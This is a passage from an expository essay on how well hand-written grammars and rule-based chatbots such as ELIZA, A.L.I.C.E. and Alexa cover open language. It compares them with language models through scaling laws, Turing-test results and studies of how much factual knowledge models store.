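| 2003 | 77 | about 600 | about 10,500 | Baldwin and colleagues |
| 2014 | 210 | 1,250 | 38,000 | Flickinger |
| 2018 | 250 | 1,400 | 40,000 | Flickinger |
| 2025 | 298 | 1,398 | 44,366 | Zamaraeva and colleagues |

The 2003 version did badly on kinds of text it wasn't built for. Baldwin, Bender and colleagues (2004), in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, tested it on 20,000 strings of written British English. The lexicon contained every word in only 32% of the strings. The grammar produced an analysis for 57% of those, and 83% of the analyzed strings had a correct one, so about 15% of the sample was analyzed correctly. Among strings whose words were all in the lexicon, missing lexicon entries still caused 40% of the failures, often because a word was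 listed in one role but not another, such as "table" as a noun but not as a verb. Missing constructions caused another 39%. The same grammar analyzed more than 80% of new text of the kinds it was built for, which were conversations about appointments and emails about online purchases.

Later versions are far better. *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018) compares the 2014 and 2018 versions by the share of sentences for which an annotator confirmed a correct analysis. That share rose from 80% to 89% on Wikipedia articles and from 79% to 93% on a technical essay, though improved annotation software contributed a little. *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing* (Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2023) reports that the 2023 release produced some analysis for an average of 96.96% of sentences across 30 collections of text, and a correct one for 93.77%. The developers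 check each release against these collections, so the grammar would probably do somewhat worse on entirely new text.

Long sentences remain harder. In a test on Wall Street Journal text that Flickinger reported in 2024, every sentence of up to five words received an analysis, but only 76% of those with 41 to 45 words did. This is what one would expect if each extra word is another chance to hit a gap in the grammar. Computing limits also play a part. *Spanish Resource Grammar version 2023* (2023) reports that a faster parser raised the share of sentences with any analysis, right or wrong, from 74% to 92% for the Spanish Resource Grammar, the second-largest grammar of this family.

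Constructions also have a long tail, but the rare ones affect few sentences. Flickinger counted how often each of the ERG's 300 constructions occurred in a collection of 114,000 sentences. The most common, which joins a word such as a verb to its object, occurred 557,081 times. The one for reading "two thousand three" as a year occurred twice. Thirty constructions occurred fewer than ten times each, so deleting all thirty would affect at most 270 sentences, or 0.24%. The tail gets longer closer to the level of individual words. In the news-style text that Zamaraeva and colleagues analyzed, 97% of the syntactic rules appeared, compared with 79% of the word types and 61% of the lexicon entries.

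Rare constructions are also easy to overlook. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, an 1,800-page reference work, doesn't cover sentences like "The best thing to do is buy a new bicycle", although Flickinger found one in every 3,000 sentences of a large American collection. In 2024, the ERG still lacked an analysis of "Nobody move".

Filling a gap can make the grammar less strict. The 2014 version listed common compounds that begin with a plural instead of using a general rule, because English has "systems analyst" but not "flowers garden". The 2018 version has a general rule, which is used in 1,055 sentences in the test collection, but it also accepts "flowers garden". To keep the rule without that mistake, somebody would have to list the plurals it allows.

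The ERG is nonetheless good evidence for hand-written rules. Its source, excluding the lexicon, was about 32,000 lines in 2002, which a small team can read and maintain. A few hundred syntactic rules are now enough to cover the structure of most edited English. But the grammar took decades of expert work, and it only finds structures.

### Infinitely many sentences from a finite grammar

A linguist in the tradition of Noam Chomsky might object that the coverage table counts the wrong thing. Speakers don't learn sentences one at a time. They learn a finite grammar, which yields infinitely many sentences, most of which nobody has ever said. Church and Patil give an example with just two rules:

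```
noun phrase → John
noun phrase → noun phrase "and" noun phrase
```

A short set of rules can produce "John", "John and John", "John and John and John", and so on forever. An unlimited variety of sentences therefore doesn't prove that a language needs a long description, but it does mean that a rule writer can't cover the language by listing its sentences.

The objection is largely right about the size of grammar. The ERG's few hundred rules support it, as does a rough calculation by Mollica and Piantadosi. They estimate that an English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, including around 700 bits for syntax and 12 million for word meanings. The figure for meanings depends on a guess that each of 40,000 words and idioms takes 300 bits. The figure for syntax is far too small to encode a grammar like the ERG, which stores much of its information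 in the types it assigns to words. But even if the syntax figure were a thousand times too low, meanings would still make up most of the total.

A grammar determines which structures are possible, though, and a listener has to pick one. Even the two-rule grammar assigns two structures to "John and John and John", five when there are four Johns, and fourteen when there are five. The number of analyses the ERG finds also rises with sentence length. *Towards Holistic Testing* (Oepen, Flickinger and Bond, 2004) reports that, on excerpts from tourism brochures, the ERG found an average of 6 analyses for sentences of five to nine words and 136 for sentences of 15 to 19 words. The only 35-word sentence had 2,372.

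In the two-part code, the choice of analysis is part of the corrections. Picking one of 136 equally likely analyses takes log₂ 136, or about 7.1 bits, so a million such sentences would need 7.1 million bits on top of the grammar. A program can use fewer bits only by storing knowledge of which analyses are likelier, including what people put in boxes and what fits in suitcases. Oepen and colleagues, who work on the ERG, called finding the intended analysis an "AI-complete" problem, meaning that solving it fully would take general intelligence.

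Developers of such grammars leave the choice to statistical models trained on sentences that annotators have already resolved. Oepen and colleagues report that early models picked exactly the right analysis more than 80% of the time on ambiguous sentences that annotators had fully resolved, so much of the choice follows from regular preferences. On a harder, more varied set of 7,918 test sentences, Zamaraeva and Gómez-Rodríguez found that the parser's first choice exactly matched the annotators' analysis 33% of the time. This rose to 42% when a neural network first predicted the type of each word and the parser discarded the alternatives.

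Bad choices explain part of the gap between 42% and the 93.77% of sentences with a correct analysis among the candidates. Some long sentences also exceeded the parser's memory, and an exact match is a strict standard. A score that gives credit for partly correct structures was 0.80 out of 1. But the better result came from adding a learned model to the hand-written grammar at the step where the parser had to choose.

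### Scaling laws and the statistics of language

The same long tail also affects language models. Their developers measure progress by the loss, the average number of bits per token (a word or word fragment) a model needs to encode unseen text. This is the second term of the two-part code. As developers increase the training data or the number of parameters, the reducible part of the loss falls roughly as a power of that quantity. This pattern is called a neural scaling law.

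A popular explanation starts from Zipf's law. Suppose a model learns separate pieces of knowledge in order of frequency, and the k-th piece matters in proportion to 1/k^(1+a). After the model learns the first n pieces, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^(−a), a power law. With a = 0.1, learning ten times as many pieces removes only about a fifth of the remaining loss. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) develops a related argument that connects word frequencies to scaling through Heaps' law and a hypothesis about how the unpredictability of text grows with its length. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys proofs that a learner facing such data has to memorize rare examples.

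Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the actual exponent, using a different kind of tail. Words influence one another over long distances, but more and more weakly. The theory has three steps:

1. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
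2. The more context a model can use, the less uncertain the next token is. The reducible uncertainty falls as n^(−γ) with the length n of the context.
3. Putting the distance from step 1 into step 2 gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on two collections of text and compared the predictions with small language models that they trained themselves.

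| | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Extra data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple generated stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 136 times |

The last column follows from the exponents. The observed learning curves agreed with the predictions within the margin of error over most of the range. One weakness is that Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained models, because no sample is large enough to count long contexts directly. However, models of quite different designs gave similar values. The experiments covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The theory concerns the amount of data, so it does not predict how many parameters a model needs.

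A power law in the loss does not by itself prove that the data has a long tail. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small networks to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 points and 50,000 connections. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, yet the loss still fell as a power of both data and parameters. With text, they found an exponent for data of about 0.5, at which four times the data would halve the reducible loss, a much faster improvement than Cagnetta and colleagues found. The two teams used different text and fitted their curves differently, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out a constant for the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The evidence for the tail therefore rests much more on direct counts of words and constructions than on the shape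 of scaling curves.

Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models, which are in effect tables of word sequences and what follows them, to fall well short of their exponent. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples, so a table soon needs entries for sequences that no training text contains. A deep network can apply what it has learned from one sequence to similar ones, whereas the table needs a separate entry for each.

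## Why rule-based dialogue fails in open conversation

A chatbot can reply to a sentence without working out its structure or meaning. It only has to recognize something in the message and return words that fit, which may take far fewer rules than a grammar does. Since the 1960s, programmers have built such chatbots with keywords, large libraries of patterns and lists of possible requests. All these designs handle some exchanges very well, but they fail soon after a user leaves the kind of exchange the programmers planned for.

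### Keywords and rearranged sentences

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that keeps a conversation going mostly by handing people's own words back to them. ELIZA processes each message as follows:

1. It scans the message for keywords and swaps pronouns where necessary, so that "my" becomes "your".
2. It chooses the keyword with the highest rank. "Everybody" can outrank "I", for example, because people who say that everybody laughed at them usually have somebody particular in mind.
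3. It tries the patterns listed under that keyword until one matches, which splits the message into numbered parts.
4. It builds a reply from a template attached to the pattern. The next time the same pattern matches, it uses the next template, to avoid repeating itself.
5. If it finds no keyword, it makes a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user said earlier.

One of Weizenbaum's illustrations uses this pair:

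```
pattern:   (0 YOU 0 ME)
template:  (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)
```

Each 0 stands for any number of words, and the 3 inserts the third part of the message. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the third part is "hate", and ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you". A therapist might well say that, but "Could you call a taxi for me" fits the same pattern, and ELIZA would reply "What makes you think I call a taxi for you".

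Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. In this kind of conversation, the user supplies the knowledge the program lacks, so the program can be small. The largest keyword list Weizenbaum mentioned had about 50 entries.

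ELIZA discards everything the user types, apart from a few remarks it saves for later, so it can't draw conclusions from what the user has said. If a user says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, ELIZA can't infer that he may be widowed or divorced. Weizenbaum considered such inferences the real test of understanding. He traced ELIZA's inability to make them to the program itself rather than to its keywords, so he didn't expect a longer keyword list to help.

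### Forty thousand patterns

Richard Wallace thought a longer list of rules would help a great deal. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, he reports that his chatbot has about 41,000 entries, compared with about 200 for ELIZA. Each entry, called a category, pairs a pattern with a reply in a simple language called AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language). More than 500 volunteers contributed to the project. At perhaps 150 characters per category, the whole collection would take up about 6 megabytes. That is too long for a compact program, but anyone can read a category and correct it.

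AIML also lets authors reuse answers. One category rewrites "Do you know who Socrates is?" as "Who is Socrates?", and does the same for any other name, so the author needs only one answer per person. A category can also depend on what A.L.I.C.E. said last, which lets the program take part in knock-knock jokes. After asking who is there, it adds "who?" to whatever the user types, such as "Banana" or "Orange".

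Other categories rely on vague replies. A.L.I.C.E. can reply "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" to any message that begins "I need help". Wallace points out that this reply suits both someone installing Linux and someone with a troubled marriage. But it would sound obtuse to a father who had written "I need help telling my son that his dog died". If he rephrased this as a question and no specific pattern matched, A.L.I.C.E. would choose a line such as "What's your sign?" from its list of replies to unrecognized messages.

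Judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test, ranked A.L.I.C.E. the most human program in 2000 and 2001. In 2001, ten judges chatted for about 15 minutes with each of eight programs and two people, and one judge ranked A.L.I.C.E. above one of the people. The contest ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize.

### Intents and slots

The voice assistants of the 2010s, including Amazon's Alexa, had a more modest aim. Their developers listed the actions an assistant could perform, called intents, and the details each action required, called slots. For "Set a pasta timer for ten minutes", the assistant fills in a form like this:

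```
intent:    SetTimer
duration:  10 minutes
name:      pasta
```

Ordinary code then starts the timer. If the user leaves out the duration, the code detects the empty slot and prompts the user to fill it. A trained statistical model usually matches the user's words to an intent, so this design is not purely rule-based. The model can recognize phrasings that no developer wrote down, but it can only match them to intents that somebody has defined.

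Suppose a user says "Wake me an hour before my sister's flight lands". The assistant may have an intent for alarms and another for flight times, and both may work perfectly. But the alarm's slot takes a time of day, and unless a developer has connected the two intents, the assistant won't look up the flight, subtract an hour and put the result in the slot. It may also have no record of which flight the sister is on. The assistant will probably ask what time to set the alarm for, when a person would ask for the flight number.

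### Wallace's claim that people repeat themselves

Wallace argued that 41,000 patterns were not too few, because what people say varies much less than they think. Frequencies in his logs fell steeply, as Zipf's law describes. About 2,000 words accounted for 95% of the first words people typed, and a first word had on average just under two possible successors. In any one run of the server, users triggered only a few thousand of the categories. According to the New York Times' *Approximating Life* (2002), Wallace estimated that about 40,000 replies would let A.L.I.C.E. respond to 95% of what people said to it.

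He also argued that most casual conversation is "stateless", meaning that a good reply depends only on the latest message. As a teenager with no interest in sports, he had answered every "Did you see the game last night?" with "No, who won?" The method evidently kept people talking, as The New York Times reports that the average conversation with A.L.I.C.E. grew from three or four exchanges to 20.

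Alexa's record in Japan supports him too, at least for commands. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a report on the Japanese launch of Alexa's new version, cites Amazon's figure of nearly 30 billion customer interactions with Alexa there in three years. In the year before the launch, the older version carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions, such as turning on an air conditioner. If each request triggered one action, these would make up about a quarter of an average year's interactions. A system with a fixed list of intents can handle requests like these very well.

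The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told the New York Times that Wallace's idea of conversation was "basically wrong" because A.L.I.C.E. had no knowledge of the world. Wallace could reply that it doesn't need any if its answers are good enough. His own figures offer a better basis for criticism.

The figure of 2,000 words covers only the beginnings of sentences, and knowing that a message starts with "my" barely helps predict how it will end. The average of two successors is also misleading because it seems to count every first word equally. Many words appear only once in the logs and so can have only one successor, while "I" has a great many and begins a large share of all messages.

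Part of the repetition Wallace found may also have arisen because people were talking to a chatbot. Many of them asked where it lived, what its name was and what it looked like, which friends rarely ask each other. People who expect little from a program may also keep their messages simple.

A more basic problem with the 95% figure is that matching a message is much easier than answering it well. A single category with only a wildcard as its pattern matches every possible message, so by that standard a chatbot that always asked "What's your sign?" would cover 100% of conversation. A useful measure of coverage would count only the messages that get a suitable reply, and Wallace wrote that a significant percentage of messages usually reach the wildcard category. Under the idealized Zipf calculation for single items, 40,000 rules would cover 78% of uses. AIML's rewriting rules should improve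 on that, but its vague replies count as answers only if the user accepts them.

Context then multiplies the number of cases. Wallace tested about 40 lines for starting a conversation, such as "What is your favorite movie?" Suppose each line can get five short responses, such as "yes", "no", "why?", "not really" and "you first". Replying to every combination takes 40 × 5, or 200, categories. If a suitable reply depends on the last two exchanges, the number is

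200 × 200 = 40,000

which is nearly as many categories as A.L.I.C.E. had in total. With three exchanges it is 8 million.

Nobody would write all of these, because many combinations need the same reply and a program can store facts instead of listing histories. For example, after mentioning Samuel Clemens, A.L.I.C.E. can save his name under "he" and use it when the user asks "Who is he?" This works until the conversation includes a second man. If the user brings up Clemens's brother and then asks "When did he die?", the program needs another rule to decide which man the user means.

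### What a conversation adds to its sentences

Pronouns are only one way in which a message can depend on earlier ones. Suppose a user is booking a restaurant through an assistant.

| The user says | What the assistant has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Is the second one quieter?" | Which list of restaurants the user has in mind, and which came second |
| "Actually, make it Saturday." | Which earlier detail to replace, and whether a table is still free |
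| "Did it ever stop raining in Leeds? Anyway, eight o'clock." | That the weather is a digression, and that eight o'clock belongs to the booking |
| "Book it and tell Ana, unless she's away." | That there are two requests, and whether Ana's absence cancels the message or the whole dinner |

The older designs have partial remedies. A.L.I.C.E. can split a message that begins with "yes" into two parts and answer both. ELIZA has no such rule and, once it finds a keyword, deletes everything after the next comma or period, so it never reaches a second request. An assistant with slots can replace Friday with Saturday if its developers provided for date changes.

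But references, corrections, digressions and multiple requests can also occur together. "Actually, the second one, and tell Ana" combines a correction, a reference and multiple requests. The four can occur, alone or together, in 15 ways, so an assistant with 100 intents would have to handle 1,500 cases, even before accounting for differences in wording. A general rule, such as replacing the old date with a new one, can cover many cases at once. But as with the conflicting cabinet rules, each rule may look correct on its own and still fail when combined with another. The date rule fails when the user has just asked when Ana's flight leaves, and "make it Saturday" refers to the flight.

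Wallace was probably right that many exchanges at a party don't require keeping track of this much. But any message from a user can depend on earlier ones, and the program has to detect when it does.

### What 95% per turn means over ten turns

Suppose Wallace's estimate were correct in the stronger sense, so that 95% of replies were suitable. If a program handles each turn with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through n turns without one is

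P(no failure) = pⁿ

For ten turns this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 20 turns, the average length of a conversation with A.L.I.C.E., it is 36%.

| Turns handled well | Ten-turn conversations without a failure | Twenty-turn conversations without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |

To get 95% of ten-turn conversations right, a program has to handle about 99.5% of turns correctly. A program that fails on one turn in 20 must therefore reduce its failures to about one in 200. Each new rule fixes fewer failures than the last, because the remaining failures come from many different rare inputs.

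In practice, failures cluster in the same conversations, as gaps in vocabulary do, so the share of ten-turn conversations without a failure could be well above 60%. But one failure can also lead to others. If an assistant books the wrong restaurant, every later question about the booking starts from that mistake.

How much a failure matters also depends on what the user wants. Someone chatting for fun may laugh at a silly reply and continue, as A.L.I.C.E.'s visitors evidently did, but someone arranging a trip can't ignore a wrong date so easily.

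### ELIZA against language models

Researchers still use ELIZA as a baseline in Turing tests, in which a judge chats by text and decides whether a partner is a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analyzes 4,730 games that volunteers played online. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a more controlled version with 500 paid participants. In both tests, the judge had one partner and up to five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time and had to pick the person.

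| Test | ELIZA judged human | Language models judged human | People judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22% | GPT-3.5, best prompt: 20%; GPT-4, best prompt: 49.7% | 66% |
| 2024 | 22% | GPT-3.5: 50%; GPT-4: 54% | 67% |
| 2025 | 23% | GPT-4o: 21%; GPT-4.5 with a persona: 73% | 77% against ELIZA; 27% against GPT-4.5 with a persona |

ELIZA, a design from 1966, did slightly better than GPT-3.5 in the first test and GPT-4o in the third. Jones and Bergen suggest that it benefited from not sounding like a language model. Its replies were short and did not offer much help, and because they were evasive, they contained no factual errors. Some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI system. Its score fell to 15% among judges playing their first game, though there were only 39 such games.

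In the 2024 test, judges who recognized ELIZA as a machine mostly mentioned its unnatural replies and its lack of awareness of context. One would expect both weaknesses in a program that discards most of its input.

The scores reflect style as well as conversational ability. The same model, GPT-4.5, won 36% of its games with minimal instructions and 73% when Jones and Bergen told it to act like an introverted young person who used slang. GPT-4o was tested only with the minimal instructions, so its 21% doesn't mean that it converses as badly as ELIZA. A machine's voice can also reveal that it isn't human. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken test of models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. In English, listeners judged the systems human 0 to 38% of the time, compared with 87% for human speakers.

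These games were also short, with a median of eight messages in the 2025 test, so ELIZA had few chances to contradict itself or forget something. Longer games would probably have widened the gap. Even so, ELIZA stayed near 22% in all three tests, while the best language model rose from about even odds to outperforming the human participants.

Hand-written rules did better when they controlled a conversation rather than supplying all its content. In 2017 a University of Washington team won the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams building chatbots to discuss popular topics. Its chatbot, Sounding Board, used hand-designed modules to steer the conversation and filled them with news, facts and other material from the internet. Unlike Wallace and his volunteers, the team didn't have to write the content by hand. The contest compared whole systems, so we can't tell from the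 result how much the rules contributed.

### How Amazon rebuilt Alexa

Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of Alexa based on language models, in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon had first shown the new Alexa more than a year earlier and that the project had been delayed. Amazon said the new version was "rebuilt from the ground up", which made it much more conversational and able to get more done.

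*Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) explains that Alexa+ was free for all Amazon Prime members by October 2026. Amazon had also combined Alexa+ with Rufus, its shopping chatbot, to create Alexa for Shopping. That assistant had more than 400 million users in a year, according to company figures in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026). The user count doesn't measure how well Alexa for Shopping or Alexa+ handles conversation.

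In a demonstration at the Japanese launch that month, a presenter asked Alexa+ about free weekends in July, then what to take on a mountain hike, and then for rainwear recommendations. When she asked for the second one, Alexa+ added it to her shopping cart. She immediately requested a restaurant table for four. The conversation changed topic several times and referred back to an earlier list, both of which are difficult for a system that handles each request as a separate intent. Amazon chose the sentences, so the demonstration can't show how often Alexa+ succeeds at home. Amazon also says it designed Alexa+ to keep the context when users begin a conversation in a browser and continue it on another device.

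Language models converse well, but they brought a problem that the old Alexa didn't have. Amazon's engineers noted that the models "don't inherently support APIs", the interfaces through which one program gives another exact commands, so a model can talk about a lamp without being able to switch it on. Amazon's solution was to create "experts", which it defines as groups of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions. Through them, Alexa+ can use tens of thousands of services and devices. Constellation Research's *Amazon's Alexa gets a brain transplant, showcases Amazon Bedrock, Nova* adds that a routing system chooses a language model for each task from a selection that includes Amazon's Nova models and models from Anthropic.

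Alexa+ still works with Echo speakers and existing smart-home equipment. Users can now ask for light in many more ways, including ones that depend on what they said a minute ago, but Alexa+ must still send the lamp the same exact command.

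## How much knowledge a language system has to store

A language model can recognize a question about when a museum opened however the user words it, but it can't work out the year from the question. It has to store the year or look it up elsewhere. A system that can talk about anything needs a very large number of such facts, and information theory sets a lower limit on the space needed to store them.

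### What one fact costs

Some answers need no space of their own. A program that can multiply can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored it. But nothing about a museum's name, city or collection determines the year it opened. If a program can narrow the year down to a period of 500 years and has no reason to prefer any of them, choosing the right one takes

log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits

General knowledge can reduce how much a program has to store. If the program contains the fact that all museums of a certain kind opened within the same 60 years, it needs only about 6 bits to store each one's opening year. Those 6 bits are arbitrary, so the program can't derive them by reasoning.

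Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with random biographies, which makes the cost easy to calculate.

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| City of work | Always the employer's headquarters | 0 |

Each person requires about 47 bits, plus the name. The city of work adds no bits per person, because a program can store the 263 headquarters once and reuse them for everybody. For 20 million people, the largest number in the experiments, any program would need at least about 930 million bits to store the other five facts reliably.

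### Bits per parameter

To find out how many such facts a network can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li turned the biographies into English sentences with varied wording and trained networks on them from scratch. From each network's accuracy, they calculated the fewest bits it could have stored. Networks of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter, as long as each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the figure fell to 1 bit.

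Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it had no pattern and contained 704 bits, or 11 per token. They trained networks on larger and larger sets of strings and measured how many bits each network saved when encoding them. The total rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no information about the strings.

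The two figures differ partly because the studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues counted any reduction in uncertainty about a string that never changed. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their networks also had to learn the surrounding sentences and recognize the same fact in different wordings. Morris and colleagues measured networks with at most 20 million parameters, so applying either figure to a commercial model is an extrapolation.

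At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. If so, limited capacity can't be the only reason why a network of this size stores less knowledge than much larger models.

Training conditions probably explain much of the rest. Ordinary text repeats famous facts many times and obscure ones only a few times, and most of it contains little worth storing. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and showed the model each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model may therefore need far more parameters than the facts require because its training was inefficient.

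### Fourteen hundred obscure questions

Bojie Li (2026) tried to measure how much knowledge real models have stored in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. He assembled 1,400 questions whose answers can't be deduced. About 40% come from Wikidata, a public database, and ask for facts such as the year a bridge opened. Another quarter name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Most of the easier questions came from the language model GPT-5.

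Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, from well known to very obscure, using a ranked series of six models. The first and smallest had half a billion parameters, the fifth had a trillion, and the sixth was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into tier 3, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 contained questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

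He then compared the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, with their sizes. With N in billions of parameters, the scores followed a line of the form

score = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + constant

with an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounted for 91% of the variation. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points.

The ladder produces part of this pattern by itself. The half-billion-parameter model answers only tier 1, by definition, and so scores one-seventh, while the trillion-parameter model answers five tiers and scores five-sevenths. Before Li tests any other model, the score therefore rises 57 points over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points per increase. But models from 19 developers also fell close to the same line, which the ladder doesn't guarantee.

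Many of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Among these models, total parameter count predicted scores better than the number used per token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41, as one would expect if the facts are spread across all the experts.

Whether a model knows a fact seems to depend more on how often text states it than on how famous its subject is. Models knew the names of prominent things much better than their dates. Writers mention a famous bridge thousands of times, for example, but seldom add the year it opened. Models also did better on the founding years of academic journals than on those of similarly prominent towns. Li attributes this to bibliographies, which are full of journal names and dates, whereas a town's founding date usually appears in one section of its Wikipedia page.

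### Skills that shrink and facts that don't

If developers had found better ways to pack facts into parameters, newer models would score higher than older ones of the same size. Li tested this with 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement.

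Skills have followed a very different course. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / actual parameters

Researchers trained a family of small reference models and fitted two curves, one for how prediction error falls with size and one for how test scores rise as the error falls. They used the curves to estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's score, then divided that size by the model's actual size to get its density. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model released about four months earlier. Four of the five tests covered logic, mathematics or programming, and the fifth, MMLU, relied heavily on knowledge.

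If the same law applied to Li's questions, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points per month, ten times the rate he found. He also calculated monthly gains on other tests from developers' published scores.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at fixed size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
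| MMLU-Pro (harder, with more reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |

Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The Densing Law could not hold for long for arbitrary facts. At one doubling every 3.3 months, density grows about 155-fold in two years. The facts that fill a network at 2 bits per parameter would then have to fit in a network about 155 times smaller, at about 310 bits per parameter, but each parameter is usually stored in only 16 bits.

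*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that its model, with 3 billion parameters, performs about as well as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on difficult mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The report suggests that such reasoning fits into a small core, while broad knowledge of the world needs more parameters. But it also lists "general-purpose capabilities" among the things that need more parameters, so a small model's success at mathematics doesn't imply that open conversation can be compressed in the same way.

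### How far to trust the probes

Li originally aimed to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it, but his method is very imprecise for this purpose. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 on either side of the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, he estimates 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Very few open models are that large, so the fitted line is based on little data at that size.

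Refusals also count as wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li thinks the later estimate is lower because the model declined to answer more often, not because it is smaller.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the code from the first version of the paper and found worse problems. Contrary to the paper's description, the code rounded negative tier scores up to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which often guess wrongly instead of declining to answer. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because two researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that his AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about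 four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. In the revised version, he dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions.

The finding that matters most here, that models of a fixed size have not become meaningfully better at recalling facts over time, held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC got the same result in every variant they tried, including ones that controlled for developer and model family. They objected only to Li's claim that this falsifies the Densing Law, which was never meant to cover factual recall. They also have doubts about that law, because its reference models are tiny and because developers may have spent more computing power on training small models.

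A flat trend fits Li's explanation that facts can't shrink, but it could also arise because training text has kept mentioning obscure facts about as rarely as before. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates these explanations by putting a known set of facts into a model. Errors on those facts suggest that the model lacks room to store them, while errors on facts left out of the set suggest missing coverage. Li can't make this distinction because he doesn't know what each developer's training text contained.

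Recall also depends on more than storage. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that after reasoning, models can produce facts that they fail to produce directly, even over many attempts. In Li's tests, reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, but it didn't help in the most obscure tier. So the probes slightly underestimate what some models have stored, but reasoning doesn't seem to make up for missing facts.

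### How little of it is English

The language itself contains much less information. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated 12.5 million bits for an English speaker by adding up five parts.

| Knowledge | Lower bound, in bits | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
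| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
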